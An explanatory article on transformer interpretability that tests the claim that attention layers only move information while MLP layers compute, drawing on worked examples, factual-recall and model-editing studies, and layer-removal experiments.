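# Does Attention Only Move Information While MLPs Compute?

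## What do attention layers and MLP layers each do, and what exactly is the claim?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, neural networks that stack two types of layers. Attention layers let each position in a text take in information from other positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers or FFNs, apply the same function to each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, often summarize the difference with the slogan "attention moves information, MLPs compute."

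The claim that attention moves information while MLPs compute is in current use, usually with a hedge. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, write that attention "primarily moves information between token positions", while people often treat MLP layers as where more abstract processing happens. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe attention as routing between positions and MLPs as computing within one. Part of this description is true of every standard transformer, trained or not, and the rest is a guess about what training produces.

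### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. The vector has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

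Since layers only add, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the source of much of the vocabulary here, treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer "reads" by multiplying the stream by one matrix to pick out what it uses, and "writes" by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product back to the stream. Two layers can exchange information along one direction in the stream while others use different directions. A feature is a direction that stands for a recognisable property of the text, such as being about a bridge.

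### What an attention head does

An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. The head first computes a score for every position j from the start of the text up to i:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one:

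A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average over the positions it reads from, and passes the result through a fixed matrix:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

A head applies softmax(xᵀ W_QK x) to W_OV x. Working code uses four smaller matrices per head (query, key, value and output) and divides the scores by a constant, but the result is the same. W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, and W_OV is the product of the value and output matrices. Both products pass through a bottleneck of typically 64 or 128 dimensions. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) states in a proof that the rank of W_OV is at most the width of that bottleneck, so a head transfers only a small part of a vector.

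The QK circuit, the part of the head that contains W_QK, determines where the head attends. The OV circuit, the part that contains W_OV, determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues call the two "completely separable". The attention pattern A only mixes vectors across positions, while W_OV transforms the vector at each position in the same way. One could replace either matrix without changing the other.

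Separability causes visible errors. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found that a head which makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the QK circuit compares "keep" with the current word, "in" or "at", while the OV circuit links "keep" to the next word, "mind" or "bay". Nothing in the head relates the current word to the next one, given "keep".

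### What an MLP does

An MLP layer takes the stream at one position and computes

m(x_i) = W_down σ(W_up x_i)

W_up maps the vector to a larger space, usually four times as wide. The function σ then acts on each number separately. A simple choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; many models use GELU, a smoothed version. W_down maps the result back to the original width. Each number in the middle space is a neuron, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) rewrites the layer as a sum over neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to the strength of that response.

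### A head copies, an MLP combines

In a small example, a text has two positions and the residual stream has two dimensions. Position 1 holds a bit a in its first dimension and position 2 holds a bit b in its second, so x₁ = (a, 0) and x₂ = (0, b). The task is to produce a AND b at position 2, which is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Nothing at position 2 depends on a yet, so a head has to copy it from position 1. Suppose the head at position 2 puts all its weight on position 1 (softmax never gives a weight of exactly one, but it can come arbitrarily close), and W_OV is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The head then outputs (a, 0). Adding this to x₂ gives (a, b), so position 2 now holds both bits, but they have not yet been combined.

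The MLP needs only one neuron. With W_up = (1, −1) and ReLU, the neuron's value is ReLU(a − b), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is 0, and 0 in the other three cases. With W_down = (−1, 0), the layer subtracts that value from the first dimension, leaving a AND b there.

| a | b | Stream at position 2 after the head | Neuron, ReLU(a − b) | Stream after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
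| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) |

Beckmann and Queloz give the same account with words instead of bits. At the token "Bridge", an attention head brings in the feature for "Golden Gate" from earlier in the text, and an MLP combines the two into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

Could the head have produced the AND alone? With a fixed pattern it could not. Suppose it puts weight α on position 1 and 1 − α on position 2 whatever the bits are. Then every number it outputs has the form pa + qb, and the old residual stream plus any constant bias only turn this into c + pa + qb. Any function f of that form satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1). For AND the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no choice of W_OV will do. (A later step could still recover the answer from a + b by testing whether it exceeds 1.5. But then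 the test is the nonlinear step, and it happens outside the head.)

Now let the attention pattern depend on b. Position 1 gets the score 20b − 10, where the constant −10 comes from a bias or from positional information, and position 2 gets the score 0. W_OV keeps only the first dimension. When b is 1, the weight on position 1 is about 0.99995 and the head outputs approximately a. When b is 0, the weight is about 0.00005 and the head outputs almost 0. The head therefore computes a AND b to within 0.0001, without an MLP. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) goes much further, building MLP neurons out of attention heads.

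The nonlinearity comes from multiplying the pattern P by the values V (the vectors that the head averages), both of which depend on the text. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) writes a small change in a head's output as (δP)V + P(δV), where the first term comes from the change in where the head attends and the second from the change in what it carries. If the pattern is fixed, the first term is zero. That paper compared the two terms in tests on variable binding, where a model must keep track of which item goes with which. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 gave one result and Llama 3.2 gave the opposite, so dropping either term in general would be risky.

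### Three claims in one slogan

"Attention moves information, MLPs compute" can mean at least three things about attention:

1. Only attention carries information from one position to another.
2. Once the attention pattern is fixed, a head is linear in what it carries.
3. In trained models, attention does no computing that matters to the task.

Call these the crossing claim, the linearity claim and the no-computing claim. People slide between them, and they need very different support.

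The crossing claim is true by construction in a standard transformer. The only position that appears in the MLP's formula is x_i, so nothing from position j can enter, whatever the weights are. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) shows this in diagrams where the MLP's weights attach only to the vector at each position and never to the index that runs along the text. This restriction comes from how engineers wire transformers, not from MLPs themselves. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a plain MLP, with no attention, that received all the token vectors of a sequence joined into one long input. It developed the symbolic mechanism under study in all five training runs. The crossing claim also leaves open what else attention does, since attention might change some of the information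 it moves.

The linearity claim is also true by construction. With A fixed, h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j is a weighted sum of vectors, each multiplied by the same fixed matrix. Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers there are. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't make a model with MLPs linear, because the MLPs still apply the nonlinear function σ.

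Before each layer reads the stream, the model normalises the vector's size. As Ferrando and colleagues point out, this step is linear (up to a constant) only if the scaling factor is also held fixed. Some recent models also add a gate to the attention layer. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's weighted average by a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current position's content. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this lowered average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.026 to 5.761. They attribute the gain partly to the nonlinearity that the gate adds to an otherwise linear low-rank map. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a recent language model, describes a similar gate. For such models, the linearity claim holds only if one freezes the gate along with the attention pattern.

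The linearity claim is less informative than it may seem, because it holds only when the attention pattern is fixed, and in ordinary use the pattern changes with the text. Exceptions include the variant in *Positional Attention* (2024), whose attention weights depend only on position, and some heads in ordinary models that mostly attend to the previous token. For a typical head, the claim describes the OV circuit but not the QK circuit. An MLP with ReLU also becomes linear once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. In the worked example, a neuron fixed in either state could no longer produce the AND. Since this kind of linearity doesn't show that MLPs do not compute, it doesn't show that about attention either.

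The remaining claim, that attention does no computing, is empirical. The equations allow a head to compute AND through its attention pattern, but experiments must determine whether trained heads do anything like this. One clear counterexample would refute the claim as stated above, but not the weaker claim that attention "primarily" moves information. Testing the weaker claim requires a way to measure how much computing each kind of layer does.

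*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) provides evidence that supports the claim. It examines how a model combines the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split in two, which happens at the second token. The study paired cases where this succeeded with cases where it failed, and used activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another and measures what changes. For pairs with the same first token, patching the attention output at the second position closed 1% of the gap between failure and success, while patching the MLP output closed 53%. The 1% was almost inevitable, because sharing a first token made the attention outputs in the two runs nearly identical to begin with. The 53% is more informative because it shows that much of the combining happens in the MLP. This result covers one task in one early layer, and it fits the toy example well.

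### What counts as routing and what as computing

Testing the claim that attention does no computing requires a definition of computing. One workable approach is to define routing as selecting which information goes where, without changing its content beyond a fixed re-encoding, and computing as producing a task-relevant quantity that was not already present in any single input. An input here is one of the separate quantities that a component takes in, such as a or b. Under these definitions, the copying head routes and the MLP after it computes.

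The head with the content-dependent pattern is harder to classify. In any single run, it just selects, delivering either a or almost nothing. Across all four combinations of bits, however, its output is a AND b, which neither position contained. By the definition above, the head therefore computes by routing.

In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) draw a measurable distinction between updates that rearrange information within the directions a representation already uses ("reconfiguration") and updates that add directions or change how many the representation effectively uses ("innovation"). Across 15 models that process images and text, attention scored 0.06 on innovation and the feed-forward layers scored 0.21. On a measure of how much an update mixes positions together, attention scored 0.61 and the feed-forward layers scored 0.02. Replacing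 the trained attention weights with random ones raised the innovation score to 0.44, so attention's low score results from training.

This does support a difference between the layers, but adding new directions is a poor measure of computing. The MLP in the worked example computes the AND without adding a direction, because it writes the result into a dimension that *a* already occupied. A head could add a direction without computing anything if it copied *a* into an unused dimension.

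Linear maps are a borderline case under any definition. A fixed W_OV that rotates a vector only re-encodes it, and everyone would call that moving. But Elhage and colleagues also found a head that, with "Israel" earlier in the text and "K" as the current token, raises the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. That name was nowhere in the text and came from the weights, through a linear map. One can call this re-encoding "Israel" or recalling a fact, and the mathematics is consistent with both. Elhage and colleagues never found a definition even of copying that fully satisfied them. Their best statistic classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as significantly copying, but in slightly larger models they found heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense.

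Sums raise a related problem. If a task calls for a + b, a head with a fixed attention pattern can produce it up to a constant factor, even though neither input contained the sum. By the definition above, this is computing, though of the weakest kind. Beckmann and Queloz concede in a footnote that a head's value and output matrices can also combine and recall information. They still regard MLPs as the main place for such work, because MLP matrices are larger and hold most of a model's parameters. That is a fair reason to expect MLPs to do most of it, but not to assume that attention does none.

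The word "routing" also has a second sense, in which nothing travels between positions. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small MLPs replace a single one, and engineers use "routing" for the step that picks a few of them for each token. The 15-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues choose 8 out of 128. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, finds something similar inside the ordinary MLPs of GPT-2 Small. In layer 11, one neuron fires on 94.7% of tokens when a group of seven others is silent and on 0.5% when all seven fire. Balogh reads this as a switch that determines whether a token gets substantial nonlinear processing. This kind of routing is conditional selection within a single position, so an MLP can do any amount of it without contradicting the crossing claim.

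## Where did the view come from, and what evidence supports it?

The two halves of this view come from different groups working on different problems. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wanted to know what MLP layers do, since they hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. A year later, Elhage and colleagues looked for a description of attention heads that would make small models understandable. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, then combined the two halves to explain how a model recalls a fact. Much of the evidence since then has come from studies of factual recall.

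### Attention as movement

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the "fundamental action of attention heads is moving information". They offered this as a way to read the equations, not as an experimental result, so it supports the crossing and linearity claims but provides little evidence about whether trained heads compute. Their simplest illustration is a model with no layers, which turns each token's vector directly into a prediction. That prediction uses no information from other tokens, so the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

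"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) mainly studies models without MLPs, partly because MLP layers had been much harder to make progress on. It also describes heads that don't fit well with the view that attention only moves information. Some heads attend mostly to the current token, so they move almost nothing between positions. They write out roughly the negative of what they read, perhaps to clear space in the residual stream.

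### An MLP as a memory

The idea that an MLP resembles a memory dates from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits it to the transformer's inventors. Geva and colleagues later examined what a trained model stores in that memory.

The reading needs only a change of names. Call each row of W_up a key k_i, and the matching column of W_down a value v_i. With ReLU as the nonlinearity, the MLP's output is then

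m(x) = Σ_i ReLU(k_i · x) v_i

The dot product k_i · x measures how well the stream vector x matches each key, and ReLU turns that match into the coefficient of the memory. The layer then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. Earlier "neural memory" designs used the same recipe with softmax in place of ReLU, so that the coefficients summed to one. (These keys and values are not the ones inside an attention head, but the resemblance is real. A head matches and averages over vectors that it computes from the text, while an MLP does so over a list that training has fixed.)

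The neuron that produced a AND b in the earlier worked example also fits this description. Its key is (1, −1), which matches "a without b", and its value is (−1, 0), which removes a. So "memory" and "computation" can describe the same formula, and we can't tell from the formula alone which word better fits a trained model.

Geva and colleagues randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one key in layer 1 responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes". In higher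 layers, they were more often about meaning. A key in layer 13 responded to text that breaks off inside a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7".

Geva and colleagues had much weaker evidence that values store the right next token than that keys detect patterns. To interpret a value, they multiplied it by the matrix that the model uses to produce its logits, which gives a ranking of possible next tokens. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that came next in the passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may write in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. The evidence on keys is also incomplete, because it comes from the 25 passages that activate each neuron most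 strongly, and these may not resemble the many that activate it more weakly.

The word "memory" seems wrong for a whole layer. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories at once. In at least 68% of cases, the token ranked highest by the layer as a whole was not ranked highest by any single memory in it. The layer blends hundreds of stored vectors into an output that none of them contained, which is close to what "computing" means in the slogan.

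### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng and colleagues wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal activations. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, except that they put one saved activation back in its place. The effect of that activation is the change it makes to the probability of the right answer o:

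effect = P(o | noise, one clean activation) − P(o | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contributions recovered 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, attention mattered more.

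A restored activation can affect the output through any component that comes after it, so Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Clean activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had been acting through the MLPs above them. Activations from higher layers hardly depended on the MLPs. Freezing the attention layers in the same way did not produce this shift.

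Based on this, they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject's name and output memorized properties of the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They noted that this agreed with Geva and colleagues' view of MLPs as stores of knowledge and with Elhage and colleagues' view of attention as copying. The proposal is nearly the present slogan, though the MLPs' role in it is recall. Recall counts as computing under the earlier definition, since "Seattle" is nowhere in the prompt.

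### Editing as a test of location

If a middle MLP stores the fact, changing that MLP should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built a method for doing this called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the whole matrix W_down as one memory, whose keys are patterns of activity across the MLP's neurons. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the average neuron activity k at the end of "Space Needle" in a range of contexts. It then searches for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

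W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how strongly neurons are active together. Including it keeps the disturbance to other memories small. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the success of these edits confirms very little about where facts are stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several different layers. If editing works because it reaches the place where a fact is stored, then edits should work best where tracing finds the strongest effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other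 layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last, including for facts that tracing placed elsewhere.

A successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact, so the case for MLP storage rests on causal tracing. Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is located. Their result doesn't favor attention over MLPs, because they traced and edited only MLP layers.

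In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether "knowledge" is the right word for what MLP weights store. They called the thesis that these weights store facts, sometimes in as few as two to five neurons, "at best, an oversimplification". When they applied the methods used to find fact neurons to grammar in the language model BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural form but tends to occur with plural nouns. Switching off such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form.

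Niu and colleagues also checked what else changed after a ROME edit. After GPT-2 XL was edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made the model send people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still sent people with "tooth pain" to the dentist. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of token use rather than facts. The Rome test may be too strict, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately, so a correct edit to one would leave the other unchanged. The toothache case is stronger evidence, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" mean the same thing.

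Their strongest evidence against the division of labor itself comes from repeating the causal traces. They could not distinguish the early MLP site from the late attention site on grammatical prompts, or on many factual ones. The two sites were still indistinguishable when they averaged the effects over prompts, so a few unusual prompts cannot explain the result.

### Enrichment and extraction

The mismatch that Hase and colleagues found led to a more detailed account of recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how models retrieve facts rather than where they store them. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

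The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in a window of middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before it receives the answer.

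Geva and colleagues examined what information the subject's position holds by the time the answer leaves it. They converted the vector there into a ranking of tokens, took the top 50, and counted how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers the share approached 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs in the same way cut it by less than 30%. This is the best support in the factual-recall work for giving MLPs the larger role, but the measure detects only what the output matrix can decode into tokens, an approximation that is least accurate in early layers.

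Attention layers mostly carry out the final step. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top token was the answer. MLP layers did this in 31.3% of prompts. In the subject's own vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads were not just passing on the top-ranked token. They selected one attribute from many, depending on the relation. "Apple" follows only from "Beats Music" and "is owned by" together, so this step resembles the head that computed AND through its attention pattern more than the head that copied a bit. Some of these heads also store the link between subject and attribute in their own weights, which they would not need if they only moved information.

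The 2022 and 2023 accounts are both based on GPT-family models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing across 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier accounts, with large effects in early MLP layers. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the large effects were in early attention layers.

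Choe and colleagues' follow-up test did not support their earlier result for the Qwen-based models. They restored the stream but held one type of layer to its corrupted output. This showed that the early MLPs were important in GPT and LLaMA, as expected, but doing the same to the early attention layers in the Qwen-based models barely changed anything. Choe and colleagues think the test fails to suppress attention properly. A cruder test, which set the outputs of five layers in a row to zero, again suggested that attention was important. They conclude that the Qwen-based models store facts in early attention layers, but the results may have a simpler explanation. A clean attention output at the end of a subject's name carries information about the earlier parts of the name, so restoring it may only give the later layers the subject's identity. Even so, the GPT-2 XL results can no longer be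 assumed to hold for transformers in general.

### Putting split words back together

Recalling a fact takes many layers, which makes it hard to tell what each layer did. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (June 2026) uses a much smaller task, described earlier, in which Llama 2 7B has to join the two pieces of a split word. Busigin and Pinter split words that the model normally reads as one token. They scored each split by how closely the vector at the last piece, taken near the end of the model, resembled the vector for the intact word. Splits with higher scores also led to more similar predictions. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the best-scoring fifth of splits and 24% of the time in the worst-scoring fifth.

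They then paired successful splits with failed ones that shared one piece. For example, "fo" + "lder" works (0.94) but "fo" + "od" fails (0.51), and "po" + "or" works (0.91) but "err" + "or" fails (0.48). They applied activation patching to more than 12,000 such pairs, always at the second piece, and measured how far it pushed the failed run toward the successful word.

| Pairs share | Example | Gap closed by layer-1 attention output | Gap closed by MLP output |
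|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | fo+lder, fo+od | 1% | 53% (layer 1) |
| Last piece | po+or, err+or | 53% | 28% at most (layer 2) |

As noted earlier, the 1% was close to inevitable, and the second design biases the result in the opposite direction. When the two words share a last piece, everything that distinguishes them has to come from the other position, and only attention can move it. The architecture guarantees this, but the experiment also shows that most of this transfer happens in a single layer, the same one whose MLP does much of the combining.

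In further tests of what attention delivers, three heads together closed 39% of the gap. Swapping their value vectors accounted for nearly all of the effect, while swapping queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, so the heads attend to the same positions in both runs but move different information. That information is only weakly aligned with the finished word (an average cosine similarity of 0.053, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is about as close as a trained model has come to the copying head and combining MLP of the worked example. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families, though some needed up to ten layers to complete them.

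Busigin and Pinter also reject the idea that the layer-1 MLP retrieves the word from a key-value memory. When they multiplied the MLP's output by a factor between 0 and 1, the score rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, with no threshold at which a stored word suddenly appeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they scaled the output after the MLP had produced it, and scaling a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect. The key-value memory that Geva and colleagues described in 2020 didn't involve discrete lookup either, since they found hundreds of memories active at once. The score was still 0.78 with the MLP's output set to zero, so other layers must also help produce the right word.

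### Grammar divides differently

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from grammar. They gave seven models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 rules of English. For each rule, they looked for the 1% of units (single entries in a layer's output) whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

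For agreement, as in "these horses" rather than "this horses", most of these units were in MLP outputs. For three other groups of rules, most were in attention outputs. The first group covers words like "ever", which usually need a negation earlier in the sentence. The second governs which noun "himself" can refer to, and the third links a question word such as "what" to the gap it fills later in the sentence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLPs tend to handle local dependencies and attention long-distance ones.

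An MLP can't handle a dependency between two words by itself, however short the distance, because attention must first bring information about both words to one position. The result therefore shows where the difference between good and bad sentences is most visible, which may not be where the model computes it. The result is also somewhat at odds with the slogan. If heads only moved information for MLPs to process, we would expect MLP outputs to separate good sentences from bad ones for distant dependencies too. However, the data can't rule out that the heads are moving the result of a computation an MLP did at an earlier position. Kryvosheieva and colleagues showed that switching off the units they found in the residual stream affects grammatical choices, but the comparison between attention and MLPs is only correlational.

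### How people state the view now

By late 2026 the view had become standard background. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents it in a section on basic concepts. It states that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose" information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. The survey cites Geva and colleagues' first paper and Meng and colleagues for the claim about MLPs, so that half of the view still rests on the early studies of MLP memories and factual recall. The memory interpretation has also lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces the feed-forward layer by noting that it can be interpreted as a module for retrieving knowledge.

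The survey's wording is looser than the slogan. "Primarily" and "often" allow for exceptions, and "compose" implies that attention does more than move information. It is hard to think of a finding that would contradict a sentence so qualified, which may be part of why it has lasted.

Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper, has changed its wording more. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that MLP layers process information within a position, while attention layers "conditionally move and process information" between positions. Both kinds of layer therefore process information in the newer description. Chris Olah co-wrote both papers. The change arose because Anthropic's earlier method for tracing a model's steps took the attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why a head attended where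 it did. On many prompts, that turned out to be the main thing that needed explaining.

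## What happens when whole attention or MLP layers are removed?

Studies of factual recall, split words and grammar each test the slogan on one narrow task. Removing whole layers is a cruder test, but it covers more of what a model does. In many language models, deleting a quarter of the attention layers hardly changes scores on standard benchmarks, while deleting as many MLP layers does serious damage. Removal shows how much a layer contributes to a task, but it takes other evidence to tell whether the layer contributes by computing or by moving information. A model should fail without an attention layer that it needs for moving information, even if that layer computes nothing, so these results don't support the claim that attention doesn't compute.

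### Choosing which layers to drop

Removing a layer is easy because a layer only adds its output to the residual stream. If a layer takes in the vector x and outputs f(x), removing it means passing on x instead of x + f(x), usually without retraining.

There are far too many combinations of layers to test them all, so researchers rank layers by how much each one changes the stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, did this for blocks, where a block is an attention layer together with the MLP that follows it. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored the two kinds of layer separately, using

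S = 1 − cos(x, x + f(x))

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors before and after the layer. It equals 1 when the two point the same way, so a layer that barely changes the stream's direction scores close to 0. He and colleagues averaged the score over 256 passages of web text. They then removed the lowest-scoring attention layers (attention drop) or the lowest-scoring MLP layers (MLP drop).

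The score ignores changes in the vector's length. If x is (10, 0), an output of (0, 1) turns the stream slightly and gives S ≈ 0.005, while an output of (5, 0) makes the vector 50% longer and gives S = 0. Averaging over tokens can also hide large changes to a few of them. A layer that turns 1% of tokens by 45 degrees and leaves the rest alone has an average score of about 0.003, lower than the 0.005 of a layer that turns every token slightly. If that 1% includes the positions where the model gives its answers, the layer could still be essential despite its tiny score.

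The score is good at finding attention layers that a model can spare. Mistral-7B averages 67.0 on four benchmarks when intact, 66.9 without the eight lowest-scoring attention layers, and 49.6 without eight attention layers picked at random. So only some attention layers are expendable, and most of these are deep in the model. Removing the eight deepest attention layers also gives 66.9, but when twelve are removed, choosing layers by score works better than removing the deepest (64.8 against 61.5).

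### Attention drop and MLP drop

The main comparison by He and colleagues uses eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Layers of each kind | Intact | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 80 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 |

Guessing would score about 37.5, so dropping MLP layers removed roughly half of Mistral-7B's margin over guessing, while dropping attention layers removed almost none of it. The largest model, Llama-2-70B, could lose many more attention layers. It still scored 73.8 without 32 of them, but only 55.7 without 32 MLP layers.

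Performance can drop abruptly as more attention layers are removed. On four of the benchmarks, Llama-3-8B averaged 67.6 when intact, 67.4 without 8 of its 32 attention layers, and 65.8 without 12. Without 16 the average fell to 55.4, and without 20 to 38.6, not far above guessing. Most of the drop between 12 and 16 removed layers came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, where the score fell from 63.9 to 38.2.

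MMLU is also an exception to the usual result that removing MLPs does more damage than removing attention. In *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024) removed either the attention layers or the MLPs from the top third of Llama-2-7B. The average over their four benchmarks fell from 54.3 to 52.5 without attention and to 43.4 without MLPs, which agrees with He and colleagues. On MMLU alone, however, the score fell from 46.6 to 39.4 without attention and only to 43.9 without MLPs. Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. One possible reason is that models usually answer MMLU questions with the letter of the right option, which late attention layers may have to fetch from the prompt.

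It is also unclear how much of the damage from MLP drop comes from losing the missing MLPs' computation. Mistral-7B scored 58.6 after losing eight whole blocks, but 53.4 after losing only eight MLPs. The two procedures may remove different layers, but the result suggests that part of the harm comes from keeping attention layers without their MLPs. Later layers then receive attention outputs that no MLP has processed, which did not happen in training. The choice of layers also matters. In He and colleagues' experiments, Mistral-7B scored 61.7 on MMLU without four MLPs, whereas *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing four lowered the score from above 60% to below 30%.

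### Why attention layers change the stream so little

Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Data-Free Pruning of Self-Attention Layers in LLMs*, explain this with the Attention Suppression Hypothesis, which proposes that deep attention layers learn to mute their own output, leaving the processing to the residual stream and the MLPs. To test this, they divided the length of each attention layer's output vector by the length of its input vector in a 40-layer LLaMA model. The ratio was about 1.4 in the first layer, 0.3 in layers 5 to 16, below 0.15 after layer 22, and 0.08 in the last layer.

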